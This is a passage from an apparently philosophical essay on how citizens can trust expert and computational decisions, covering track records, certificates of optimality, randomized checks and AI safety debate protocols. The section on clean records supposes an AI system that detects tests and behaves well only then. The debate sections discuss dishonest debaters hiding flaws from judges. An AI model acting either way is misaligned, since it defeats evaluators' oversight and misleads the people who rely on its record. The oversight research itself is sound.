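Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A councillor who can't tell whether an engineer is right today may still be able to tell whether he was right last year, because novices can often judge a claim later that they couldn't judge when the expert made it. Goldman imagines a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone could assess it in 2001, but on the day people in the street will be able to check it by looking up. Repeated successes of this kind are hard to put down to luck, particularly when the expert had to choose from thousands of possible answers. They also give novices some reason to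 trust the people a proven expert has trained or recommended.

To judge an expert by results, a novice has to recognise success and know roughly what would have happened without the expert. Recovery from a cold, for example, is weak evidence of a doctor's skill, because most colds clear up whatever the doctor prescribes.

The remaining kind of evidence is the number of other experts on each side. It is harder to use than it looks, because the councillor has to judge whether those experts reached their opinions independently.

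### Why more experts may add little

Suppose the councillor at first thinks the bridge is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that each engineer gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. One engineer tells her it is unsafe. He would say this with probability 0.8 if it were unsafe and 0.2 if it were safe, a ratio of 4 to 1, so her confidence that it is unsafe should rise from 50 to 80 percent. If another engineer does his own calculations and agrees, the ratios multiply to 16 to 1, and her confidence should rise to 94 percent. A third independent report that agreed would take it above 98 percent.

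Now suppose that the other engineers sign whatever the first one writes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so each signature has a ratio of 1 to 1 and her confidence should stay at 80 percent, however many of them sign. Goldman proves that this also holds for followers who agree only some of the time, as long as they are as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when he is right.

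Real cases usually fall in between. If a second engineer copies the first engineer half the time and does his own work the other half, he will agree with a correct "unsafe" report 90 percent of the time and with a mistaken one 60 percent of the time. His agreement is then only 1.5 times as likely when the report is correct as when it is mistaken, so the councillor's confidence should rise from 80 to about 86 percent.

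A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If ten engineers who all copied one colleague say the bridge is safe, and two who worked separately say it is unsafe, the evidence favours "unsafe" by 16 to 4. Goldman similarly argues that creationists' views would not deserve more belief than those of evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered the scientists.

Experts' agreement can count even when they have seen each other's work. If an engineer looks hard for mistakes in a colleague's report and then agrees with it, her agreement adds support because she might have found one. But engineers who have never met can make the same mistake if they learned from the same textbook or use the same software. Goldman considers such shared influences very common within a field.

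In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can sometimes add something even when they are not independent. This argument has some merit. If the twenty signatories had watched several engineers at work before deciding whom to follow, their choice would be evidence about the engineer they chose. The councillor would still need to find out how they had made that choice.

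### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about ordinary citizens. She accepts that they cannot assess complex scientific reasoning directly, but she thinks policies based on that reasoning can still be democratically legitimate, provided citizens can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree.

Her first criterion is expertise, which she ranks on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. The second is honesty, which citizens have reason to doubt if an expert has a conflict of interest, has fabricated data or repeatedly misrepresents opponents. Experts should also behave responsibly by submitting their work to peer review, sharing their data and answering objections. In one of her examples, someone who rejects evolution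 claims that there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist.

Finally, citizens should look for a consensus among the experts who pass these tests. If there is one, they should accept it despite a few dissenters, and if there isn't one yet, they should suspend judgement.

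Anderson applies the criteria to human-caused global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can use them easily. But she reports that American public opinion on global warming differs from the scientific consensus. She looks for the causes partly in the country's political culture and hopes that democratic reforms might help. The criteria may also be harder to use than she thinks. Few people learn at school how to judge whether a survey of scientists used a fair sample. Someone who already distrusts climate scientists may use the criteria to pick out the wrong experts.

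Global warming is also an unusually good case for her, because it has a huge literature and scientific academies have issued formal statements on it. The councillor can look up the engineers' qualifications and employers, and notice if one of them ignores objections, but no academy has issued a statement on the bridge and there is no consensus to find. Most calculated decisions are like this, since they concern one bridge, one patient or one town's buses.

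### Trusting machines

Computers make Hardwig's problem worse in one respect. Even when many people share the checking of an expert's work, somebody has usually followed each part of it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that no human can examine and justify every step behind a computer simulation's output. Durán, discussing Humphreys, notes that mathematicians can and often do read a proof through.

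Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that nobody needs to examine every step. They start from *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that people are right to trust a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of its reliability can come from four sources. For a program that predicts how much load a bridge can bear, they would work roughly as follows:

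- Engineers test whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its predictions match measurements. They might park loaded lorries on a bridge and see if it sags as far as the program predicted.
- They change the assumptions a little, or use a different model, to see whether the answer stays about the same.
- They look at how well the program and others like it have done in the past.
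- They use their own knowledge of bridges to judge whether the model leaves out anything important.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. He contrasts this approach with attempts to justify an algorithm's results by showing how the algorithm works inside. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medicine and argues that doctors can have good reason to trust a reliable AI system without being able to see how it reaches its results.

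The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments that doctors could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Medical theories have often been wrong, so London puts more weight on carefully testing whether a diagnostic program is accurate than on explaining how it works.

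The comparison with medicine is good, but it depends on features of drug testing that software may lack. Lithium is the same substance every year, while a hospital may update its diagnostic program several times a year, so last year's results would then come from a version it no longer uses. Researchers in a good drug trial also compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, and a count of a program's successes includes no such comparison.

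Reliability alone does not justify a program's decision to anybody. If the people affected have no way of knowing that the program is reliable, they have no reason to accept its results. Someone has to test the program and publish the findings, and the people affected need grounds for trusting the testers.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, deal adequately with opaque AI. The usual picture of science is a network of people who trust one another's work, and Hardwig held that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a scientist relies on an opaque program, the person at the end of the chain may have only test results. Durán and Formanek could reply that test results are evidence. That seems fair, but their reply then depends largely on how much the tests can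 establish.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a program has handled 300 cases and got every one right. Let p be its chance of failing in any single case, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows, so one can ask how large p could be before a clean record had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The limit is where

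(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the record does not rule out 1 percent. If the program then decides 50,000 benefit claims a year, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 500 wrong decisions a year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 cases without a failure.

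A clean record can also be easy to get. Suppose only one bridge in 10,000 would fail within the period of the record. An inspector who approved 300 bridges without leaving his office would have a 97 percent chance of never being wrong. The councillor would learn almost nothing from his record about whether he could recognise a dangerous bridge. She would learn more from cases in which inspectors disagreed and someone later found out who was right.

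Some decisions have hardly any precedents. A volcanologist who advises a town on whether to evacuate may have seen three comparable eruptions. Even if she was right about all three, her record is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. She may well know what she is doing, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than her record, such as her understanding of how volcanoes work.

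The calculation also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Three hundred sound steel bridges are little evidence of how a firm's first carbon-fibre bridge will perform, and a credit model tested in good years may fail in a recession. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which differences matter. The councillor can see that a new bridge is longer than the old ones, but she may need an engineer to tell her whether the length makes the firm's record irrelevant.

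In other cases nobody can check whether the decision was right. If the council closes the bridge to lorries and it stays up, the engineer who warned against it may have prevented a disaster or needlessly deprived the town of a useful road. A court that keeps a prisoner in jail because a program rated him dangerous will not learn what he would have done if released. The court can compare the program's ratings with what happens only for the people it releases, so nobody can detect the program's mistakes about the others.

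The most awkward case is a party that behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. No number of such laboratory tests would have exposed the cars, because the software produced a clean result every time. An AI system that could tell a test from ordinary use could build up a similar record. The 3/n bound would then apply only to its behaviour in tests. Unannounced checks on ordinary work are a partial remedy, provided the checkers can judge that work and the system cannot detect the checks.

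### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes a harder problem for people who rely on trust. In some fields, which Nguyen calls *cognitive islands*, a person already has to be an expert to pick out the experts. A field is an island if it has no test of expertise whose result outsiders can understand, and no link to another field that has one. Car repair is not an island, since anyone can tell whether the car starts. Nguyen thinks morality and the arts are the most likely islands. Finance may come close for a time, and Nguyen mentions the suggestion that mortgage investments crashed partly because outsiders found the field so hard to check.

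On an island, bad judgement can reinforce itself. Someone with mistaken moral views will probably choose a moral adviser who shares them, and the adviser will then strengthen those views. Nguyen's example is a member of the Ku Klux Klan, but the same thing can happen to someone who searches diligently and sincerely for good advice.

Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on islands, where people who are already fairly competent can help one another, as two good critics might. This does little to help an audience of novices, but Nguyen explains in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* that novices can often avoid the problem because many fields that look like islands turn out not to be.

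Sometimes a novice can test a whole field even when she cannot test any one person in it. Passengers cannot tell whether a particular aeronautical engineer's calculations are right, but they know that planes rarely crash. This gives them some reason to trust the profession, and therefore its licences and internal rankings.

A novice can also come to trust one field through another that relies on it. Hardly anyone can judge work in theoretical physics, but anyone can see that nuclear reactors produce power, and the engineers who build them rely on physicists. If the fields that draw on a theory begin to fail in ways outsiders can see, the outsiders have a reason to withdraw their trust in the theory, even if they have read none of it.

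These replies work well for much of the calculation behind public decisions, because engineering, medicine and weather forecasting produce results that people can see. They work less well for individual experts, since the general safety of air travel does not show which of two engineers is right about a particular wing. Also, when one field relies on another, its success supports only the parts of the other field that it uses. A working reactor is evidence for the physics its designers needed, but not for a theory about the first moments of the universe that no engineer has had to use.

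They also don't help much with choosing an objective. The councillor can judge bridge engineers partly by whether their bridges stand up, but she has no comparable test for whether the town should spend its money on the bridge or on a clinic. If moral judgements can't be checked from outside morality, she would need good moral judgement to choose a moral adviser, and an adviser's record of correct calculations would not help.

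## The view that a short check can stand in for the calculation

Supporters of this view think that many calculated decisions can be justified by giving the audience evidence about the answer itself that is short enough to go through. The audience would not have to repeat the calculation or trust whoever did it, because a wrong answer would fail the check. By contrast, a councillor who relies on an engineer's track record is betting that his next answer will be as good as his earlier ones.

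### A plan that nobody can beat

A charity kitchen makes x batches of soup and y batches of stew a day. A batch of soup feeds three families and a batch of stew feeds two, so the manager wants to make 3x + 2y as large as possible. She has to keep within these limits:

- x + y ≤ 4, because the stove has room for four batches a day.
- x + 3y ≤ 6, because soup takes the cook one hour and stew takes him three, and he works six hours.
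- x ≤ 3, because there are vegetables for only three batches of soup.

She announces three batches of soup and one of stew, which will feed 11 families. A volunteer can easily check that this plan keeps within the limits. To show that no other plan feeds more families, the manager doubles the stove limit, which gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adds the vegetable limit:

3x + 2y ≤ 8 + 3 = 11.

The argument covers every possible plan, including those with half-batches. The volunteer can follow it without knowing whether the manager found her plan by trial and error, with a computer or by luck. He also learns that a longer working day would not feed any more families, because the argument does not rely on the limit on the cook's time.

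Mathematicians call problems like this *linear programs*. Their objectives and limits are built only from sums of fixed multiples of the quantities. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, some combination of its limits gives a bound exactly equal to that solution's value. A planner with thousands of quantities to choose can therefore publish one multiplier for each limit as a certificate that the plan is optimal. Finding the right multipliers may take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

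### Proving that a route is the shortest

Routes are harder, because a route must either include a road or leave it out. But the planner with 20 towns can still look for a length that no route can be shorter than.

Suppose she publishes a number of kilometres for each town, chosen so that the numbers for any two towns add up to no more than the distance between them. Every round trip has 20 legs, and each town is at the end of exactly two of them, so any route must be at least twice as long as the total of the numbers. If they add up to 470, no route can be shorter than 940 km, and her 940 km route is as short as any. There are 190 pairs of towns, so a resident with a distance table could check all this in an evening, whereas the calculation would have taken her 13 years.

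Often no set of numbers reaches 940, and the planner has to use other facts about round trips. Suppose six of the towns lie across an estuary, so the van has to cross it at least twice. If the numbers add up to 440, and every leg across the estuary is at least 30 km longer than its two towns' numbers combined, then the bound is 880 km plus 60 km for the crossings, which is 940 km again. If the bound is still too low, the planner can divide the possible routes into those that use a particular road and those that don't, find a bound for each group, and go on dividing until no group could contain a shorter route than hers.

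The 1954 proof by Dantzig and colleagues was a lower bound of this sort, short enough to check by hand. Today's largest problems are far too big for that. The largest one solved, with 85,900 points, came from the design of computer chips (University of Waterloo, *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that solving it took more than 136 years of computer time, spread over many processors. Applegate and colleagues published a 32.2-megabyte certificate and a 6,646-line program that checked it in 568.9 hours, or about 24 days. Both times are for the same type of processor, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*, so solving took about 2,100 times as much computer time as checking.

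Testing just 826 of the 18,312 rules about round trips that the proof relied on took up nearly all of those 24 days. These 826 matched no known pattern, so the program had to test each by solving a smaller routing problem. Applegate and colleagues could have made the check much faster by including more proofs of such rules, but the certificate would then have been much larger.

Finding the best route can be far quicker than proving that it is the best. On 10 December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding short tours, received the walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. The next day he found a tour that later proved to be the shortest, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The whole computation took three months and about 44 years of computer time, and most of it went into the proof.

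No resident could read a 32-megabyte certificate. A tour of Sweden took 84.8 years of computer time, and the University of Waterloo says nobody is likely ever to produce a proof for it that people could check entirely by hand. So the residents would have to trust a computer and somebody who understands the checking program, much as mathematicians do with machine-checked proofs. But they can choose whom to trust, including the planner's fiercest critic, who can run the check on his own computer and would be glad to report a failure. The checking program is also easier to inspect than the software that found the proof, since it only has to confirm bounds already worked out.

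### Checking by tossing coins

Some checks are quick because they allow a tiny risk of error. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a famous one for products of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Weather forecasting, statistics and AI all involve multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, which makes 10¹² multiplications when n = 10,000.

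Suppose a contractor says that table C is the product of A and B. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C and records the results as a list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br). She also multiplies C by r, and if C is correct, Cr always equals A(Br). Multiplying an n × n table by a list takes n² multiplications, so the three products take 3n², or 3 × 10⁸ when n is 10,000.

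A small example shows how the check catches mistakes. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the contractor's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker sees that C is wrong. The list (1, 1) would also expose the mistake, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would not.

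A wrong table of any size fails a check at least half the time. If every coin is held fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that coin changes the gap between the two answers in the entry's row, so the two answers can agree there for at most one side of the coin. The chance that a wrong table passes 20 checks is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. Twenty checks take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, about 170 times fewer than multiplying the tables.

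By the rule of three, a contractor would need three million cases without a failure before his track record gave a bound of one in a million, and that bound would still assume that the next case was like the others. The checker's bound doesn't depend on his past or his motives, because the randomness comes from her own coin flips. She has to keep the lists secret until he has handed over C, because if he knew them in advance, he could make changes that the check wouldn't detect.

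### Questioning a more capable party

A checker can sometimes do more by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He can test her claim without seeing the colours:

1. He shows her the pens, one in each hand, and then puts them behind his back.
2. He tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
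3. He shows her the pens again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the pens differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million.

This is an *interactive proof*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes one as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*. The verifier should accept a true claim and reject a false one with high probability. Such a proof helps the person asking the questions more than it helps an audience. Onlookers might suspect that the man and his friend had agreed on the swaps beforehand, so a public meeting would still need a reason to trust the questioner's coin tosses.

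*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes two of the best-known results about the power of interactive proofs. The first concerns *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Solving such a problem may take an astronomically long time, but a verifier who questions a sufficiently powerful prover can check the answer in a reasonable time. The second, the PCP theorem, concerns solutions that a computer can check quickly. The prover can rewrite such a solution so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing if it is wrong.

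These results apply to calculations that someone has defined exactly. But a decision may also depend on whether a clause in a contract is fair or whether a medical study is well designed. The verifier can ask a person these questions, but the answers don't come from a program she can examine. Computer scientists call such a source a *black box*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for calculations that use black boxes, and they address this by making two provers compete.

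### Debate between two opponents

In a *debate*, two capable parties argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

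Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her claim, so she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob, her opponent, objects to the second figure. Alice then says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again objects to the second figure, and they continue until Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge knows that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge has to check only some additions and one number, and a debate about the primes below a billion would take about thirty rounds.

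The planner's claim that no route is shorter than hers suits a debate even better. To refute it, her opponent only has to produce a shorter route, which the judge can check by adding up its legs. If the opponent could always find a shorter route when there was one, his failure would prove her claim, whereas a resident's fifty failed tries would not.

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by the problems a judge with limited time could decide. If a single system gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can settle problems in the class *NP*, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If two opponents debate perfectly, she can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. Debates can be short because the opponents follow only one line of argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) suggests measuring the judge's effort by the smallest number of bits of the debate that she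 must read to decide correctly.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could object to the right half of Alice's range only because he knew how many primes it contained, and with a billion numbers that would have taken an enormous amount of counting. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

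### Arguments with a hidden mistake

In early trials, a lie was harder to refute in one important case. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had people debate questions, many of them about physics, before human judges. They found ways to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

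Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater could say that it has no prime factors, and split this into two claims: that it has none below some number X, and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but his opponent can't tell which without finding a factor. Whichever claim she attacks, he can split it again, until they reach a range so small that it almost certainly contains no factor.

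Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found it harder to tell honest arguments about physics from dishonest ones. Either way, the judge saw a long, complicated argument that one debater said was probably sound and the other said probably contained a mistake. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake, so she learns almost nothing if all ten are sound.

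Human experts face much the same problem. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident of many more things than they could demonstrate to a layperson in a reasonable time. A doctor may recognise an illness using concepts she learned from thousands of patients. If she has to replace those concepts with steps that a patient can check, the argument may become so long that she could no longer find a mistake in it herself. Barnes and Christiano conclude that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check in this way. One alternative they suggest is finding grounds to trust what an AI system has learned from its training, but the audience would then again have to judge whether its trust is well placed.

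### Debates designed to deal with hidden mistakes

In the *doubly-efficient debate* that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed, the first debater writes out every step of its argument, the second points to a step that it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

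Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to leave out studies with clear flaws, and she estimates how likely people are to agree that a study has one. Suppose she estimates three-quarters for one study and Bob objects. Several people then judge that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them say it has a clear flaw.

The method works only if Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write even when there is a short one that an AI system could check. The debaters must also be very good at predicting human judgements, and the number of judgements needed rises steeply if small changes in people's opinions could alter the result.

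*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require the full argument. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and a person judges the last one. At each stage, Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, provided she identified its direction correctly.

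Bob no longer has to find a hidden mistake. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can say that each part is 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice picks one, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will then be only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the mistake among ten further claims, the error will be about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose mistake she can't find herself.

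Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its parts. To win honestly, Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion would not change much if its parts were slightly less certain, and she must be able to answer every question it raises. If all her correct arguments are unstable, she loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. The protection against false answers holds only on average over many questions, so a false answer to a particular question might survive.

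An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three other researchers found and corrected it, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Checking the theory of short checks therefore took laborious work by specialists.

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again divides her claim into parts, but this time she says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument depends too heavily on a few parts, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that part. A person judges the last claim.

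Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 90 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 60 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 45 papers are sound and support it, so at least 15 of her 60 must be false examples. If Bob checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false example. If Alice had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false example could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him reject her argument as too sensitive.

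If the debate has three levels and Bob has at least a one in four chance at each, he will catch a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. About 190 debates would give him a 95 percent chance of catching it. Each debate needs one human judgement, while checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level argument in which each claim splits into 90 parts would need 729,000. Unlike the 2025 method, this method protects against false answers on each individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does.

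Li and colleagues still require Alice to have an argument that can survive a few mistakes, and to be able to answer each part of it. Everyone must also accept in advance the rule for combining the parts, such as going by the majority of papers. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for arguments divided this way as long as human judgement remains a black box.

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate is realistic, because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its result would not change if a small fraction of the human answers did. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers. In one of their methods, the sample size depends on that fraction and hardly at all on how many answers the calculation used. They suggest making calculations more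 robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

So with or without an opponent, the newest methods work for arguments that still hold when a few steps are wrong. They are unreliable for a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, because if one step is wrong, Bob has only a one in a hundred chance of picking it. Engineering calculations are often chains like this, but people can define them exactly, so certificates and ordinary interactive proofs may still work for them. The hard cases are long chains of human judgements. If a court can hold a company liable only when twenty findings all go against it, a mistake in any one finding could change the verdict, and these methods offer no quick way to check it.

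### What a check leaves unproved

Many claims have no known short certificate. For example, nobody has found a way to produce, for every possible set of towns, a short proof that a tour is the shortest, and most computer scientists doubt that it can be done. The length of a proof is also hard to predict. To prove its Korean tour shortest, the team at the University of Waterloo had to divide the problem into 2,121 smaller ones. An earlier tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States had needed 830,505, even though it had far fewer stops. The team had changed its methods in between, but says that it may just have been lucky. Some claims about the world are even harder to check. A volcanologist who recommends an evacuation can't give the town any way to confirm her forecast before the eruption.

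A certificate also proves only the statement as written. Dantzig and colleagues converted their road distances into units of 17 miles and rounded them to whole numbers. They warned that, because of the rounding, the shortest tour in those units might not be the shortest in miles. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* similarly says that the tour is shortest by the travel times from one piece of mapping software. If that software has missed a footpath, the proof is still valid, but there may be a quicker way round the bars.

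Certificates could still help with some of the problems public reason faces. A voter could not search through every lawful map to confirm that none splits fewer than eleven towns, but she might be able to check a certificate for that finding, or ask a party she trusts to check it. The finding would then be much closer to a reason she can assess for herself. But the certificate would not settle the commission's choice of objective or make a disputed turnout forecast more reliable, because the proof would take both as given.

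Even the kitchen's proof depends on figures the manager supplied. She assumed a batch of soup feeds three families, and she counted families instead of people. A volunteer who knows that the largest families come for the stew could accept every line of the proof and still want a different menu.

Debates have the same weakness where they depend on human judgement, because the theorems generally assume that the judge's answers are correct. One sample question from Irving and colleagues is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve. If all the judges are prejudiced against people who took several years off to raise children, both debaters will learn to appeal to that prejudice, and the debate will reliably produce the wrong answer.

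## The view that demanding public reasons makes decisions worse

Supporters of this view think that a demand for public reasons can make decisions worse, because an expert may drop the option she believes is best and choose one that is easier to defend. Experts who have to justify themselves to the public may learn what the public likes to hear, just as a debater whose reward depends on a judge's verdict will learn what the judge likes to hear. Supporters disagree about how much secrecy this risk would excuse.

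### Reasons invented for public use

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from the BBC's Reith Lectures, argues that publishing more can make people less honest. Someone who knows that strangers will read every word may shade the truth. Head teachers, for example, may write uninformative references. Suppose a teacher is brilliant with difficult pupils but never hands in her reports on time. In a private phone call, her head teacher would probably mention both. In a letter that she can read and contest, he may write only that she has been a valued member of staff. The new school then learns less from the letter than it would have from the call.

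O'Neill thinks that deception is the main threat to trust and that secrecy is often harmless. Patients tell doctors things that neither would repeat in public, and relatives trust one another without seeing each other's bank statements. She also points out that people in Britain reported less trust in institutions as those institutions became more open. This is weak evidence that openness does harm. O'Neill herself doubts the polls, because people who say they distrust hospital consultants still get cross when their operations are delayed. The trend suggests at most that publishing more did not end the distrust.

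She accepts checking but objects to reasons that people compose for an audience, which the audience may be unable to tell from real ones. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and test it, and that large amounts of material they can't test only confuse them. She would presumably welcome the planner's certificate for 20 towns, which a resident can check in an evening.

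### Decisions made to be defended

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops O'Neill's argument and reaches a more worrying conclusion. Inventing a reason afterwards leaves the decision as it was, but Nguyen thinks that having to satisfy the public also changes what experts decide. His *epistemic intrusion* argument concerns experts whose work is open to assessment by the general public, or by representatives who know no more about it than the public does. It has four steps:

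1. Openness of this kind requires experts to justify their actions to people who are not experts.
2. Many of the reasons on which experts act are not available to those people.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that outsiders can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Some expert reasons are fully written down but take training to assess, such as those behind a climate scientist's verdict on a computer model. Others are tacit, meaning that the expert can't put them into words. An experienced paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent help, from some combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Beginners follow explicit rules, which they gradually leave behind as they become experts. Nguyen concludes that stricter public oversight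 will make experts reason more like beginners.

Suppose a hospital lets a paediatrician admit a baby only if she records a sign from an official list, such as a temperature above 38°C. If nobody checks, she may admit the babies who worry her and write down 38.1 when the thermometer read 37.8. Nguyen calls this *deception*, and it is the effect O'Neill described. If the thermometer sends its readings straight to the hospital's records, she can no longer do this, and a worrying baby with a normal temperature goes home. Nguyen calls this *limitation*, because she can still use her judgement, but only among the babies who qualify. Over the years she may come to look mainly for the signs on the list. Nguyen calls this *guidance* and considers it the most intrusive of these effects, because she uses her own expertise less as she relies more on the list.

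He draws real cases from the work of historians and sociologists. In the early years of the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), which gives American public money to the arts, members of Congress suspected favouritism and complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets. The NEA could have replied that a play was daring or original. But a politician who knew little about theatre could not have told such an honest judgement from a favour to a friend, whereas anyone can read box-office figures. For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers chose its projects by weighing many values in words. It adopted cost-benefit analysis, which tends to neglect whatever has no price, after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favouring particular states.

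Nguyen credits O'Neill only with the point about deception, which is a little unfair. In the same lectures, O'Neill also describes schools that have reason to choose an easier examination board and hospitals that have reason to favour the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest. She blames targets backed by funding. Nguyen adds that a published number can change people's aims even when no reward or penalty depends on it. Many academics want a higher citation score even at universities that don't reward one.

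Nguyen's first case study is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its existence it relied on one main measure, *overhead*, the money a charity spends on running itself, and gave better scores to charities that spent less on it. Suppose two charities each receive £100,000 and can dig a well for £1,000. One spends £5,000 on overhead and digs 95 wells, but it employs nobody to maintain them and 40 percent soon break, leaving 57. The other spends £20,000 on overhead, including a repair crew, and digs 80 wells, of which 76 keep working. Donors who followed the score would choose the charity that provides less water. Nguyen reports that competition for good scores led real charities to employ too few people to work effectively.

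The demand for public reasons may not have caused this. Any donor can understand that wells need repairing, so the second charity has an excellent public reason for its overhead. But donors with only a few minutes to spare look at one number. Nguyen distinguishes overseers who lack expertise from overseers who lack time, and the charity case seems to be mostly about time. It is a better argument against crude scores than against giving the public reasons. The arts case supports his view better, because even a long explanation might not have enabled a politician to recognise a daring play.

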